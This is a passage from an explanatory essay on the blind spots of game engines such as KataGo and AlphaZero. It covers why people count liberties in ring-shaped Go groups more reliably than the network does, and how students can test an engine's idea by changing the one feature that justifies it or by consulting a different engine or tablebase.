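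People probably judge these groups better because they learn the definition of a liberty in their first lesson. When a position looks strange, they can count each empty intersection around a group once. KataGo's policy network has to judge the group in a single pass. Tree search gives KataGo more time but no separate way to count, because the search evaluates future positions with the same network. A fairer comparison with the network alone would give people half a second to judge each ring, and they might then do badly. Their advantage may come more from having an exact procedure than from better intuition.

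### Checking what an engine teaches

Students of these engines have the most reason to check ideas that depend on long-term judgements, arise in unusual positions, or have no support except that the engine chose them. Many of AlphaZero's most interesting ideas have all three features. A short combination is safer to trust because the student can follow every reply to the end.

In one of the puzzles, White moves a bishop to g5, inviting Black to attack it by advancing a pawn to h6. White then retreats the bishop and, a few moves later, gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White is better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on its original square. The sacrifice depends on the pawn's position, so a student who remembers only that AlphaZero tends to trade its queen for two smaller pieces has learned something false.

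The remedy is to change only the feature that supposedly justifies the idea. In this example, the student would put the pawn back and run the engine's evaluation of the sacrifice again. If the evaluation stays the same, either it or the explanation is wrong. Researchers used the same method when they opened and closed KataGo's rings, and it works best on features that rarely appear in the engine's training.

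A second engine can help, but only if it is likely to make different mistakes. For example, agreement between KataGo and Leela Zero would be poor evidence that a ring-shaped group is safe. For chess endgames with up to seven pieces, tablebases give the exact result of every position. In Go, a player who doubts an engine's evaluation of a large group can count its liberties by hand, then take the attacker's side and try to capture it.
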